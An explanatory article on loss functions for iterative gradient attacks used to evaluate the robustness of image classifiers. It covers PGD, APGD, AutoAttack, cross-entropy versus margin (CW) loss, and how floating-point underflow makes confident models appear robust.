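# Loss functions for iterative gradient attacks on classifiers

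## What does an iterative attack maximize, and why does the choice matter?

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change, usually too small for a person to notice, that causes a machine-learning model to get it wrong. Iterative gradient attacks are a common way to find such inputs for image classifiers. They change an image in many small steps, each following the gradient of a loss function, a formula that scores how badly the classifier does on the image. Researchers use these attacks mainly to test defenses, by attacking a supposedly robust model and counting the images it still classifies correctly. That count can depend heavily on which loss function the researchers choose.

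A classifier takes an image x and returns K numbers, z_1 to z_K, one for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit is also the most probable. The correct label, or true class, is y. Every other class is a rival, and the rival with the highest logit is the runner-up.

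A perturbation budget, ε, limits how far the attack may change the image. Most tests apply it through the maximum norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common budget for small color images is 8/255, which lets each pixel value rise or fall by up to eight levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The tests are usually white-box, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute any gradient. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) points out that real attackers seldom know this much, but evaluators prefer the white-box setting because a defense that works only against attackers without this knowledge is a poor one.

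### Why the attack needs a surrogate

The tester wants to know whether any image within the budget makes the classifier wrong. The 0-1 loss, which equals 1 if the prediction differs from y and 0 otherwise, expresses this directly. An attack that could maximize it would answer this question for every image.

Gradients can't guide an attack that maximizes the 0-1 loss directly. If one pixel of a correctly classified image changes by a tiny amount, the prediction almost always stays the same, so the loss stays at 0 and its slope is 0 in every direction. At the boundary between two classes, the loss jumps to 1 and its slope is undefined. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the original problem as computationally intractable. Attacks usually maximize a surrogate loss instead, which is a differentiable function that tends to be high where the classifier is wrong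 or nearly wrong.

The default surrogate is cross-entropy, which is also the usual loss for training classifiers. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Cross-entropy is 0 when the true-class probability p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. The attack problem gives no particular reason to choose it over other losses. According to Antoniou and colleagues, most of the literature has settled on three losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss (the highest rival logit minus the true-class logit) and the difference-of-logits-ratio or DLR loss (the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits). Guo and colleagues use eight, four of which came from automatic searches.

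### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the basic algorithm for climbing a surrogate. (It ascends, despite the name.) The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

x ← Proj( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

The gradient ∇L(x) gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function replaces each rate with 1, 0 or −1, so a step raises the pixel value by the step size α if the rate is positive, lowers it by α if the rate is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the rate is exactly zero. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023), the projection Proj clips the result twice, once to bring the image back within ε of the original and once to keep it a valid image. Suppose a pixel value was 100 in the original and is now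 107, with a budget ε of 8 levels and a step α of 2. If the rate is positive, the step raises the value to 109 and the projection returns it to 108.

The attack uses only the sign of each slope and discards its size because the budget limits each pixel separately. For a small change to the image, the loss rises by roughly the sum over all pixels of slope times change. If each pixel may move between −α and α, the loss rises most when every pixel moves by the full α in the direction of its slope, however gentle the slope is. The sign of the gradient is therefore the direction of steepest ascent under the maximum norm.

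This argument covers only one small step, so it does not fully explain why signed gradients do better than raw ones over a whole run. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) says this "has puzzled the robustness community since its discovery", and tentatively suggests that the abrupt changes of direction help the attack leave poor regions where the gradient is low. An attack can also use other kinds of step. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) got its most consistent results from Adam, an optimizer commonly used to train neural networks, although the sign was more efficient on some models.

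The general algorithm of Gowal and colleagues uses the gradients of a surrogate loss to update the image, but it uses the 0-1 loss, the real objective, to choose which image to keep. It can stop at the first misclassified image. If the model still classifies the image correctly, the attack has failed, even if the surrogate loss is very high.

A run can also end on a local peak of the surrogate even though a misclassified image exists elsewhere within the budget. Testers therefore use random restarts, repeating the run from several random starting points and counting a success if any run succeeds. Chiang and colleagues report results for a well-known robust model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes. The model correctly classified 47.04% of the test images after 20 steps of PGD, 45.29% after 100 steps, and 45.21% after 20 steps with ten restarts.

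PGD is also used in adversarial training, where the developer attacks the training images during training and fits the model to the altered images. Most of the models that have held up best under attack were trained with some version of this method.

### Robust accuracy and the standard tests

The percentages above are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes robust accuracy as the principal metric of robustness benchmarks. A successful attack produces an image within the budget that the model misclassifies, which anyone can check, but such an image may still exist when the attack fails. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, as Gowal and colleagues explain, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. With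 everything else equal, the best loss for attacking a given model is the one that leaves the lowest robust accuracy, because that measurement is closest to the true value.

Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size automatically, so the tester sets only the number of iterations. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, had identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two causes of failure in PGD. APGD starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint. After halving the step, it resumes from the best point found so far. Each update also carries over part of the previous move.

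AutoAttack, from the same paper, is a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as untargeted APGD with cross-entropy; targeted APGD with the DLR loss (APGD-T); FAB, a targeted attack that looks for the smallest change that succeeds; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, and a targeted one aims at a chosen class. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

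These tools remain in general use. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still presents PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack under the maximum norm. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls PGD and variants such as APGD almost the universal benchmark, though it proposes a replacement. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard. Two of AutoAttack's four parts are the same algorithm with different losses, which suggests that its designers did not trust any single loss.

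There is good reason for that distrust. Antoniou and colleagues ran PGD against 25 robust models with 100 steps, a fixed step size, no restarts and no random start, so only the loss differed between runs. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 56.00% with cross-entropy and 51.88% with the margin loss. This four-point gap is more than twice what Chiang and colleagues gained from five times as many steps, though on a different model. On another CIFAR-10 model, cross-entropy gave a slightly lower robust accuracy than the margin loss, 52.24% against 52.59%.

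Croce and Hein found a far more extreme case in a defense that classified 93.52% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.49% under APGD with the untargeted DLR loss. The DLR attack had five restarts and the cross-entropy attack had none, but that can hardly explain a gap of 89 points. Someone who tested with cross-entropy alone would have reported a model far more robust than any other in the comparison, even though almost every image had an adversarial example within the budget.

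### The gradient as a weighted sum

All these losses are functions of the same K logits, so what can differ between them so much? The chain rule gives a compact answer. If L is any loss on the logits, then

∇L = w_1 ∇z_1 + … + w_K ∇z_K, where w_i = ∂L/∂z_i

Here ∇z_i is the gradient of the i-th logit with respect to the image, which gives the change in the pixels that would raise the score of class i fastest. At a given image, these logit gradients depend only on the model and are the same for every loss. The choice of loss determines only how much weight each logit gradient gets in the next step.

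For cross-entropy the weights are easy to find. The term −z_y contributes −1 to the weight of the true class, and the derivative of the logarithm of the sum with respect to z_i is exp(z_i) divided by that sum, which is p_i. This gives the form in which Croce and Hein write the gradient:

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, with the sum over all rivals i

The probabilities add up to 1, so p_y − 1 is minus the sum of the rivals' probabilities. Each rival's share of the first term can then join that rival's own term:

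∇CE = Σ p_i ∇(z_i − z_y)

Each rival now appears through the gap between its logit and that of the true class. The last step is to take the rivals' total probability, 1 − p_y, out of the sum:

∇CE = (1 − p_y) · Σ q_i ∇(z_i − z_y), where q_i = p_i / (1 − p_y)

The softmax denominator cancels in q_i, which leaves exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over the rivals only. The q_i are therefore a softmax that leaves out the true class, so they add up to 1 and do not depend on z_y.

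In the formula, the factor 1 − p_y scales the gradient and is small when the model is confident and right. The rival weights q_i set the gradient's direction by determining how much each wrong class contributes.

### A running example

Suppose a three-class classifier gives an image a logit of 8 for the true class, 5 for the runner-up and 1 for the third class. The exponentials of these logits, relative to the largest, are 1, 0.0498 and 0.0009. Dividing each by their sum gives the true class a probability of 0.952, so the cross-entropy is −log 0.952, or about 0.05.

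| Class | Logit | Probability | Weight in the cross-entropy gradient | Weight after division by 1 − p_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 8 | 0.952 | −0.048 | −1 |
| Runner-up | 5 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.98 |
| Third class | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The rival weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so cross-entropy pushes almost entirely toward the runner-up. The ratio of the weights is exp(5 − 1), or about 55, and depends only on the gap between the two rivals' logits. If the third class's logit were 4.5 instead of 1, the weights would be about 0.62 and 0.38, and cross-entropy would push substantially toward both wrong classes. The margin loss gives the runner-up a weight of 1 and the third class a weight of 0 in both cases.

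Yu and colleagues regroup the same sum by rank. In their form, most of the weight falls on the gradient of the gap between the runner-up and the true class, which is weighted by 1 − p_y, here 0.048. The gradient of the gap between the third class and the runner-up is weighted only by the third class's probability, here 0.001.

### What the sign step removes

PGD uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient. The factor 1 − p_y is positive and the same for every pixel, so it changes none of these signs, and PGD with cross-entropy takes the same step that it would take on the weighted sum of the gaps alone. (Under a Euclidean budget, PGD divides the gradient by its length, which also removes the factor.) At least in exact arithmetic, then, a small gradient does not in itself weaken the attack.

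PGD with sign steps uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so different losses can produce the same steps. For example, maximizing −p_y instead of −log p_y multiplies the gradient by p_y. This factor is positive and the same for every pixel, so the step from any given image doesn't change. Two losses produce different steps from the same image only when the relative weights they give to the logit gradients differ enough to change the sign at some pixel.

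Invented slopes for two pixels of the example show when cross-entropy and the margin loss disagree. At the first pixel, the runner-up's gap to the true class has a slope of 0.4 and the third class's gap has a slope of −1. The weighted sum is 0.98 × 0.4 − 0.02 × 1, or about 0.37, and the full cross-entropy gradient is about 0.018. Both are positive, so cross-entropy moves the pixel up by α. The margin loss depends only on the runner-up's slope and also moves it up. At the second pixel, the slopes are −0.01 and 2. The third class now outweighs the runner-up despite its small weight, and the sum is about 0.03, so cross-entropy moves the pixel up while the margin loss moves it down. The losses disagree only when the third class's slope has the opposite sign and is more than 55 times as steep, so they would probably agree about most pixels in this image. With the third class at 4.5, a ratio of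 about 1.6 would be enough, and they would disagree much more often.

In exact arithmetic, the value of the true-class logit doesn't change how PGD moves the pixels. If it rises from 8 to 20 and the rest of the example, including the slopes, stays the same, the factor 1 − p_y falls from 0.048 to about 0.0000003, but the rival weights are still 0.98 and 0.02.

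## Why does the cross-entropy gradient vanish on confident models?

The cross-entropy gradient vanishes on confident models because computers store numbers with limited range and precision. When the true-class probability is close enough to 1, parts of the gradient become too small to store, and the computer rounds them to zero. Once every entry is zero, PGD no longer changes the image, and the attack fails even if an adversarial example exists. In exact arithmetic, a very confident model would be no harder to attack with cross-entropy than an unsure one, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

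### How scaling the logits saturates softmax

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive constant preserves their order, so the classifier makes the same decision on every image and has exactly the same adversarial examples, but its probabilities change. Each class's exponential, relative to the largest, is exp(−gap), where the gap is the top logit minus that class's logit. Multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies every gap by 10, which shrinks the exponentials of the lower classes towards zero and leaves the top class with almost all the probability, a state called saturation. Croce and Hein point out that adding a constant to all the logits leaves cross-entropy unchanged but multiplying them does not, so any classifier has an equivalent version with p_y as close to 1 as one likes.

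The three-class example had logits of 8, 5 and 1, with 8 for the true class. The table shows what happens when these logits are multiplied by 10 or 40 in single precision, the 32-bit format that most attacks use.

| Factor | Logits | Gap to the runner-up | Exact exp(−gap) | Stored exp(−gap) | Computed p_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 5, 1 | 3 | 0.0498 | 0.0498 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 80, 50, 10 | 30 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 |
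| 40 | 320, 200, 40 | 120 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0 | 1 |

With a factor of 40, the runner-up's exponential is too small for single precision and underflows to zero. The third class's exponential is smaller still, so it also becomes zero, and both classes have zero weight in the gradient. The true class's probability p_y is then computed as 1, so its weight, p_y − 1, is zero too. With all three weights at zero, the gradient is zero at every pixel.

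The gradient vanishes only because of the number format. In exact arithmetic, the runner-up's weight would be exp(160) times the third class's, so cross-entropy would push toward the runner-up alone and take practically the same signed steps as the margin loss.

Some defenses have enlarged the logits in this way, among them defensive distillation, for which secml-torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients* gives a small worked demonstration.

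### Where the whole gradient becomes zero

The smallest positive number in single precision is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The exponential exp(−gap) falls below it when the gap exceeds 149 ln 2, which is about 103. Yu and Xu give thresholds of 16.64 for half precision (16 bits), 103.28 for single precision and 744.44 for double precision (64 bits). The gap between the true class and the runner-up matters most because it is the smallest, so if the runner-up's exponential underflows, every other rival's does too.

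These thresholds are slightly idealized. Croce and Hein attribute the same failure to single precision's limited range of exponents, roughly −127 to 127. If these are powers of two, the limit is a gap of about 88. The higher figure includes subnormal numbers, which the format stores below its normal range with fewer digits, and which some hardware settings replace with zero. The gradient at a pixel is a weight multiplied by a slope, so it can underflow even when the weight does not, for example when the weight is 10⁻⁴⁰ and the slope is 10⁻⁶. Some pixels may therefore lose their gradient before others near the threshold.

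### An earlier failure in single precision

At a factor of 10, the runner-up's exponential survives but the computed p_y is already exactly 1. Floating-point formats can store a very small number accurately on its own, but not the sum of 1 and that number. In single precision, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. If exp(−gap) is no more than half that spacing, adding it to 1 gives 1 again. This happens at gaps above 24 times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 16.6. (The match with the underflow threshold for half precision is a coincidence of the two formats: 2⁻²⁴ is also the smallest positive number that half precision can store.)

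The gap in the example is 30. The true class should have a weight of about −9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, but its computed weight is 1 − 1 = 0. The runner-up keeps its correct weight of 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. PGD's step size doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so it still takes full steps, but it follows the gradient of the runner-up's logit instead of the gradient of the gap between the runner-up's logit and the true class's.

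The two directions can disagree. At the first invented pixel in the running example, the runner-up's logit minus the true class's had a slope of 0.4. Suppose the runner-up's own slope there is −0.1 and the true class's is −0.5. Raising the pixel value lowers the true class's logit faster than the runner-up's, so the attack should raise it. Without the true-class term, the computed gradient has the sign of −0.1, so PGD lowers the pixel value and increases the true class's lead. At other pixels the two signs agree, so the attack may still succeed, especially if the lead falls below 16.6 and the missing term returns.

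The same calculation for the other formats gives the following limits, assuming that the software does all its arithmetic in the format named.

| Format | Gap above which the true-class term disappears | Gap above which the whole gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| Single precision | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| Double precision | 36.7 | 744.4 |

### What common software does

Whether the true-class term disappears depends on how a program does the calculation. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, combines the softmax and the logarithm in one function. According to documentation quoted in the PyTorch forum thread *What is the difference between log_softmax and softmax?*, this function uses an alternative formulation to compute the output and gradient correctly. It avoids taking the logarithm of a probability that has already underflowed to zero.

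A comment in *softmax.cpp*, a PyTorch source file in Debian's archive, gives the formula. The program subtracts the largest logit from every logit, sums the exponentials of the results, and then subtracts the logarithm of that sum from each result. With logits of 80, 50 and 10, the first subtraction leaves 0, −30 and −70. The sum of the exponentials rounds to 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the outputs keep these values. They are log-probabilities accurate to the precision of the format, except that the true class's value should be very slightly below 0.

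The gradient depends on that tiny difference. An older PyTorch routine for graphics processors, preserved in the Android source archive, takes the stored outputs and the incoming gradient, and first sums the gradient over the classes. The standard formula for this step subtracts each class's probability times that total from the class's incoming gradient. For cross-entropy, the incoming gradient is −1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so the total is −1. The true class gets −1 + exp(0), which is exactly 0, and the runner-up gets exp(−30), or 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The combined function does not prevent this error, although it prevents other numerical errors.

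TensorFlow has a single operation that takes logits and returns both the cross-entropy and its gradient. Even with logits as input, the operation loses the true-class term at the same gap if it computes that term's weight as a rounded probability minus 1.

Yu and Xu write the gradient in terms of each logit's distance from the largest one, and differentiate the largest logit too. When the model is right, the largest logit is the true-class logit, so this gives the earlier sum of p_i ∇(z_i − z_y) over the other classes, which does not require subtracting 1 from p_y. In this form the gradient keeps a sensible direction until the other classes' exponentials underflow, at a logit gap of about 103 in single precision. Their thresholds therefore mark where the gradient fails completely, and a program that subtracts a rounded probability from 1 can go wrong at a much smaller gap.

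Auto-PGD (APGD) has a further difficulty at gaps between 16.6 and 103, because it uses the loss value to manage its steps. The computed cross-entropy is exactly 0 throughout this range, so APGD records no improvement even if the attack is closing the gap. At the first checkpoint, it halves the step size and returns to its best recorded point, which is still the starting point. The attack makes lasting progress only if it brings the gap below about 16.6 before a checkpoint returns it to the start.

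### A model with gaps in the thousands

Gaps above 103 might seem unlikely in a real classifier trained with cross-entropy, because the gradient that enlarges the logits shrinks as p_y approaches 1. The clearest known case of saturation is a classifier that Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019) trained with a different loss in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*.

The method works directly on the decision boundary, where the true-class logit equals the highest rival logit. During training, the program finds points on the boundary and expresses their positions as a function of the network's weights, so that changing the weights can move them. The loss pushes the boundary away from each correctly classified training image until it is at least a chosen distance away, and pulls it toward misclassified images.

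This loss uses distances between images, not logits, so multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes neither the boundary nor the loss. Nothing in the loss keeps the logits small, which probably explains how they could grow so large. In Yu and Xu's plot of the CIFAR-10 model's logit gaps, which extends to about 25,000, most gaps exceed the single-precision threshold.

Atzmon and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, using an attack budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255). Their model classified 81.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 79.74% after 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. The best adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the same comparison scored 53.49% under that attack. While revising the paper, the team discovered that PGD with the margin loss reduced their model's accuracy to 43.17%, below the 46.58% to 51.36% that the adversarially trained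 ResNet-18 models scored under the same attack. The team added margin attacks to the whole evaluation and reported both results.

Later tests with more steps and other versions of the attack found the same split.

| Test | Robust accuracy with cross-entropy | Robust accuracy with another loss |
|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues, PGD with 20 steps | 79.74% | 43.17% (margin) |
| Croce and Hein, APGD as used in AutoAttack | 79.67% | 41.16% (targeted DLR) |
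| Yu and Xu, PGD with 100 steps | 79.12% | 40.07% (margin) |

Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 47.99% in Croce and Hein's evaluation. Its random search did far better than a gradient attack with full access to the model's weights, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are useless for finding them.

Croce and Hein also attacked the model with six versions of PGD and with APGD, all using cross-entropy, 100 steps and five restarts. The PGD versions used three step sizes, the largest 20 times the smallest, each with and without momentum. All seven attacks left a robust accuracy of exactly 78.94%. A zero gradient would explain this match, which would be very surprising if the attacks were following a gradient. Each run would stay at its random starting point, so five restarts would test five random changes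 to the image. On this reading, the small drop in accuracy from 81.30% to 78.94% came from images that the model misclassified under random noise alone. With the margin loss, the six PGD versions left robust accuracies between 40.21% and 42.30%.

Atzmon and colleagues attributed the weakness to large gradients at the decision boundary. This fits the underflow explanation, since multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies their slopes too. But large slopes alone would not stop an attack that uses only the gradient's signs; the underflow comes from exponentiating the large gaps between logits.

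The training method did not always have this effect. A smaller CIFAR-10 network trained the same way kept 38.45% under cross-entropy and 38.54% under the margin loss. The loss seems to allow very large logits but not force them.

### Dividing the logits

Croce and Hein tested the explanation by dividing the ResNet-18 model's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacking each version with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. They used 1,000 test images and the same budget of 0.031. For each divisor, they recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries equal to zero, counting only correctly classified images.

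With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a positive constant was enough to make the estimate of robustness much more accurate. This division doesn't change the model's decisions, so any image that fools the rescaled model also fools the original.

The thresholds indicate what each division should do. Take an image with a gap of 5,000, a plausible value for this model, and a PyTorch-style calculation in single precision:

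| Divisor | Gap after division | Expected state of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | Zero |
| 10 | 500 | Zero |
| 100 | 50 | Rival terms only |
| 1,000 | 5 | All terms present |

An image with a gap of 20,000 would still have a gap of 200 after division by 100, and therefore no gradient. The divisor needed to restore the gradient varies by image, so a single constant may not suit them all. Later work chooses the scale separately for each image and step.

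Dividing the logits also changes how cross-entropy distributes its weight among the rival classes. Smaller logits give more weight to classes below the runner-up, which could in principle have helped the attack. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement, because the margin loss gives those classes no weight and still lowers the model's accuracy to about 40%.

Switching to double precision would not have fixed the original attack on most images, because a gap of 5,000 is far beyond the double-precision limit of 744. It would also have made the calculations slower.

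### Models that do not saturate

Most well-known robust models are very different from this one. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. Yu and Xu found that the gaps of a TRADES model on CIFAR-10 do not exceed 10, which is below both single-precision limits. When they attacked a TRADES model with ordinary PGD in half, single and double precision, its measured robustness hardly changed. Its robust accuracy was still 55.21% under cross-entropy, compared with 53.94% under the margin loss and 53.08% under the strongest set of attacks. Underflow can't explain the difference of about two points between cross-entropy and the strongest set.

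Cross-entropy can overestimate robustness even when the softmax is nowhere near saturation. A model trained with hypersphere embedding, another defense, has logit gaps below 1, yet cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 61.43%, almost eight points above the 53.74% left by the best known attack. Yu and Xu attribute some such cases to rounding error. A simpler explanation may also apply, since cross-entropy spreads its push over several rival classes when the gaps are small.

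Ordinary training may produce milder saturation. In the comparison by Atzmon and colleagues, an undefended network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, had 13.59% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the margin loss. Undefended CIFAR-10 networks fell to 0.00% with both losses. The MNIST result would fit a model with large logit gaps on some images, but the robust accuracies alone aren't enough to confirm this.

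The same caution applies to any defense that appears robust under cross-entropy but fails under another loss, including the one that fell from 89.48% to 0.49%. A tester can check for underflow directly by examining the logit gaps and counting the zero entries in the gradient. If the gaps are small and the entries are nonzero, underflow is not the cause.

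## What changes when the attack maximizes the gap between two logits?

The margin loss is the highest rival logit minus the true-class logit:

M = max z_i − z_y, with the maximum over all rivals i

In the running example, with logits of 8, 5 and 1, the gap is 5 − 8 = −3. The formula contains no softmax, so an attack that maximizes the gap still has a gradient to follow on models where the cross-entropy gradient has vanished. But the attack pushes toward only one other class at a time, which can be the wrong one.

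Many papers call the logit-gap loss the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who arrived at it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) while working on a different problem.

### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner wanted the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier predict a chosen wrong class t. Whether the prediction is t is a yes-or-no condition with no useful gradient. They replaced it with a function f, meant to be zero or negative exactly when the classifier predicts t, and minimized

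(size of the change) + c · f(changed image)

The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image, and if c is too large, the attack reaches class t with a bigger change than it needs.

They compared seven candidates for f. In the table, p_t and z_t are the probability and logit of the target class t, and each maximum runs over all classes except t. [a]⁺ means a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, and softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)) is a smooth version of [a]⁺.

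| Objective | Formula as printed | Mean distance, random target | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 − (cross-entropy for class t) | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| f2 | [max p_i − p_t]⁺ | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| f3 | softplus(max p_i − p_t) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| f4 | [0.5 − p_t]⁺ | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
| f6 | [max z_i − z_t]⁺ | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
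| f7 | softplus(max z_i − z_t) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

These results are for 1,000 random cases from MNIST, with Euclidean distances and pixel values between 0 and 1. For each case, Carlini and Wagner ran a 20-step binary search for the best c, with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimizer at each value. They tried three ways of keeping the pixel values valid, and the table shows results for the one that their final Euclidean attack uses. The seven objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

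Two of the formulas can't be right as printed, so the experiments must have used something else. Minimizing f1 would push the image away from class t, so its sign is presumably reversed. In f5, 2p_t − 2 is never positive, so its logarithm is undefined.

The mean distances cover only successful attacks, so f2's mean of 3.22 excludes the 56% of cases where it failed and makes f2 look better than it is. Among the four objectives that always succeeded, f6 needed the smallest changes, but only 2 to 3% smaller than f5 and f7. Cross-entropy (f1) needed changes about 25% larger. The biggest difference is that the objectives built on raw probabilities often failed, while those built on logits or logarithms never did.

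### Why the logit version won

Carlini and Wagner explain that one value of c has to balance f against the distance term for the whole run, so the slope of f should stay roughly constant. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly on the straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, which suits f6. The target's probability follows an S-curve instead. It is almost flat near the original image, so the attack needs an enormous c to start moving (about a million on average for f4). Once the curve steepens, the same c makes f outweigh the distance term, and the attack takes the quickest route to class t instead of the shortest.

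This explanation fits f4 well but not f1, to which they also apply it. They report that the gradient of f1 averages 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A gradient of p_t would behave like that, but cross-entropy for class t gives the target's logit a weight of p_t − 1, which is close to −1 at the start. When only one other class has any real probability, this cross-entropy is also almost the same function as f7, apart from a constant, and f7 did nearly as well as f6. The formulas alone therefore don't explain the poor result for f1.

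This argument doesn't apply to PGD, which has no c and, with sign steps, discards the size of the gradient. Using the margin loss there requires a different justification.

### The confidence parameter

The final attack uses a slightly more general version of f6:

f = max( max z_i − z_t, −κ )

The parameter κ sets how far the logit of the target class t must exceed the largest other logit before f stops falling. With κ = 0, f is the same as f6 and stops falling once the two logits are equal. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher.

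Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main attacks and raised it to make images that would also fool a second model. They trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data. The share of adversarial images that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. When they trained the second model with defensive distillation, reaching that rate took κ = 40.

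κ is measured in logits, so how hard a given value is to reach depends on the model. A lead of 20 is trivial for a model whose logit gaps run into the thousands and probably out of reach for one whose gaps stay below 1. κ hardly matters for robust accuracy, because the attack succeeds on an image as soon as any wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one.

### From the smallest change to a fixed budget

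To use this loss in PGD, testers drop the distance term and c, since the projection already keeps the image within the budget. In the usual untargeted version, the true class y replaces the target and the attack maximizes the loss instead of minimizing it, so the image can end up in any wrong class. Testers usually remove the floor at −κ too, which leaves M.

The resulting attack differs from the original C&W attack but often goes by the same name. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) and *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) both describe the original, then explain that their own "C&W" results come from PGD with the cross-entropy loss replaced. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) lists a "Carlini and Wagner attack" and gives only the formula for M. Clearer names exist, such as PGDCW in *Scale-Invariant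 Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022).

| | Original CW attack | PGD with the CW loss |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Smallest change that produces class t | Any misclassification within the budget |
| What limits the change | A distance term, balanced by c | Projection |
| Usual optimizer | Adam | Sign steps |
| Result for a model | An average distance | Robust accuracy at one budget |

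Carlini and Wagner designed a version for the maximum norm. Penalizing the largest pixel change directly worked badly, because the penalty acts on one pixel at a time and the largest change can alternate between two pixels. Instead, they penalized every change above a threshold τ, and lowered τ by 10% each time all the changes fell below it. This method is slow, so *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) tested it on only 100 images. The search on MNIST covered eight values of c and thirty of τ.

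Using a margin loss adds little time to an attack. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) timed 250 steps at 5.8 seconds with a margin loss and 5.6 seconds with cross-entropy. They attributed the original attack's slowness to its search.

A paper that reports "PGD" and "C&W" accuracies at the same budget is therefore often comparing two losses within one algorithm. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, models trained with larger budgets did better under "PGD" and worse under "C&W". The paper attributes this to training on many adversarial examples made with cross-entropy, which teaches the network to resist those in particular.

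### How close the gradient is to that of cross-entropy

If r is the runner-up, the gradient of the margin loss is

∇M = ∇z_r − ∇z_y

The true class has a weight of −1, the runner-up has 1, and every other class has 0. In the running example, cross-entropy gave the two rivals weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the only difference here is that the 0.02 moves from the other rival to the runner-up.

More classes can change this. Suppose the true class is still at 8 and the runner-up at 5, but the model has ten classes and the other eight all have a logit of 1. The runner-up's share of the cross-entropy rival weight falls from 98% to 87%. With 1,000 classes and 998 of them at 1, it falls to 5%, although the runner-up's logit is still 4 higher than each of theirs. Cross-entropy then pushes mostly toward the 998 unlikely classes, while the margin loss still pushes only toward the runner-up.

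*Robust Federated Inference* (2025), which attacks systems that combine the outputs of several models, uses the margin loss because it concentrates on the two likeliest classes "instead of penalizing all classes equally". That overstates the contrast, since cross-entropy weights the other classes by their probability. Gowal and colleagues expected the two losses to perform similarly because they are closely related. They found that the losses perform equally well on most models and that the margin loss does slightly better in some cases.

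Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, express the relationship as an identity. Adding the cross-entropy of the true class, −log p_y, to the log-probability of the runner-up gives

log p_r − log p_y = z_r − z_y = M

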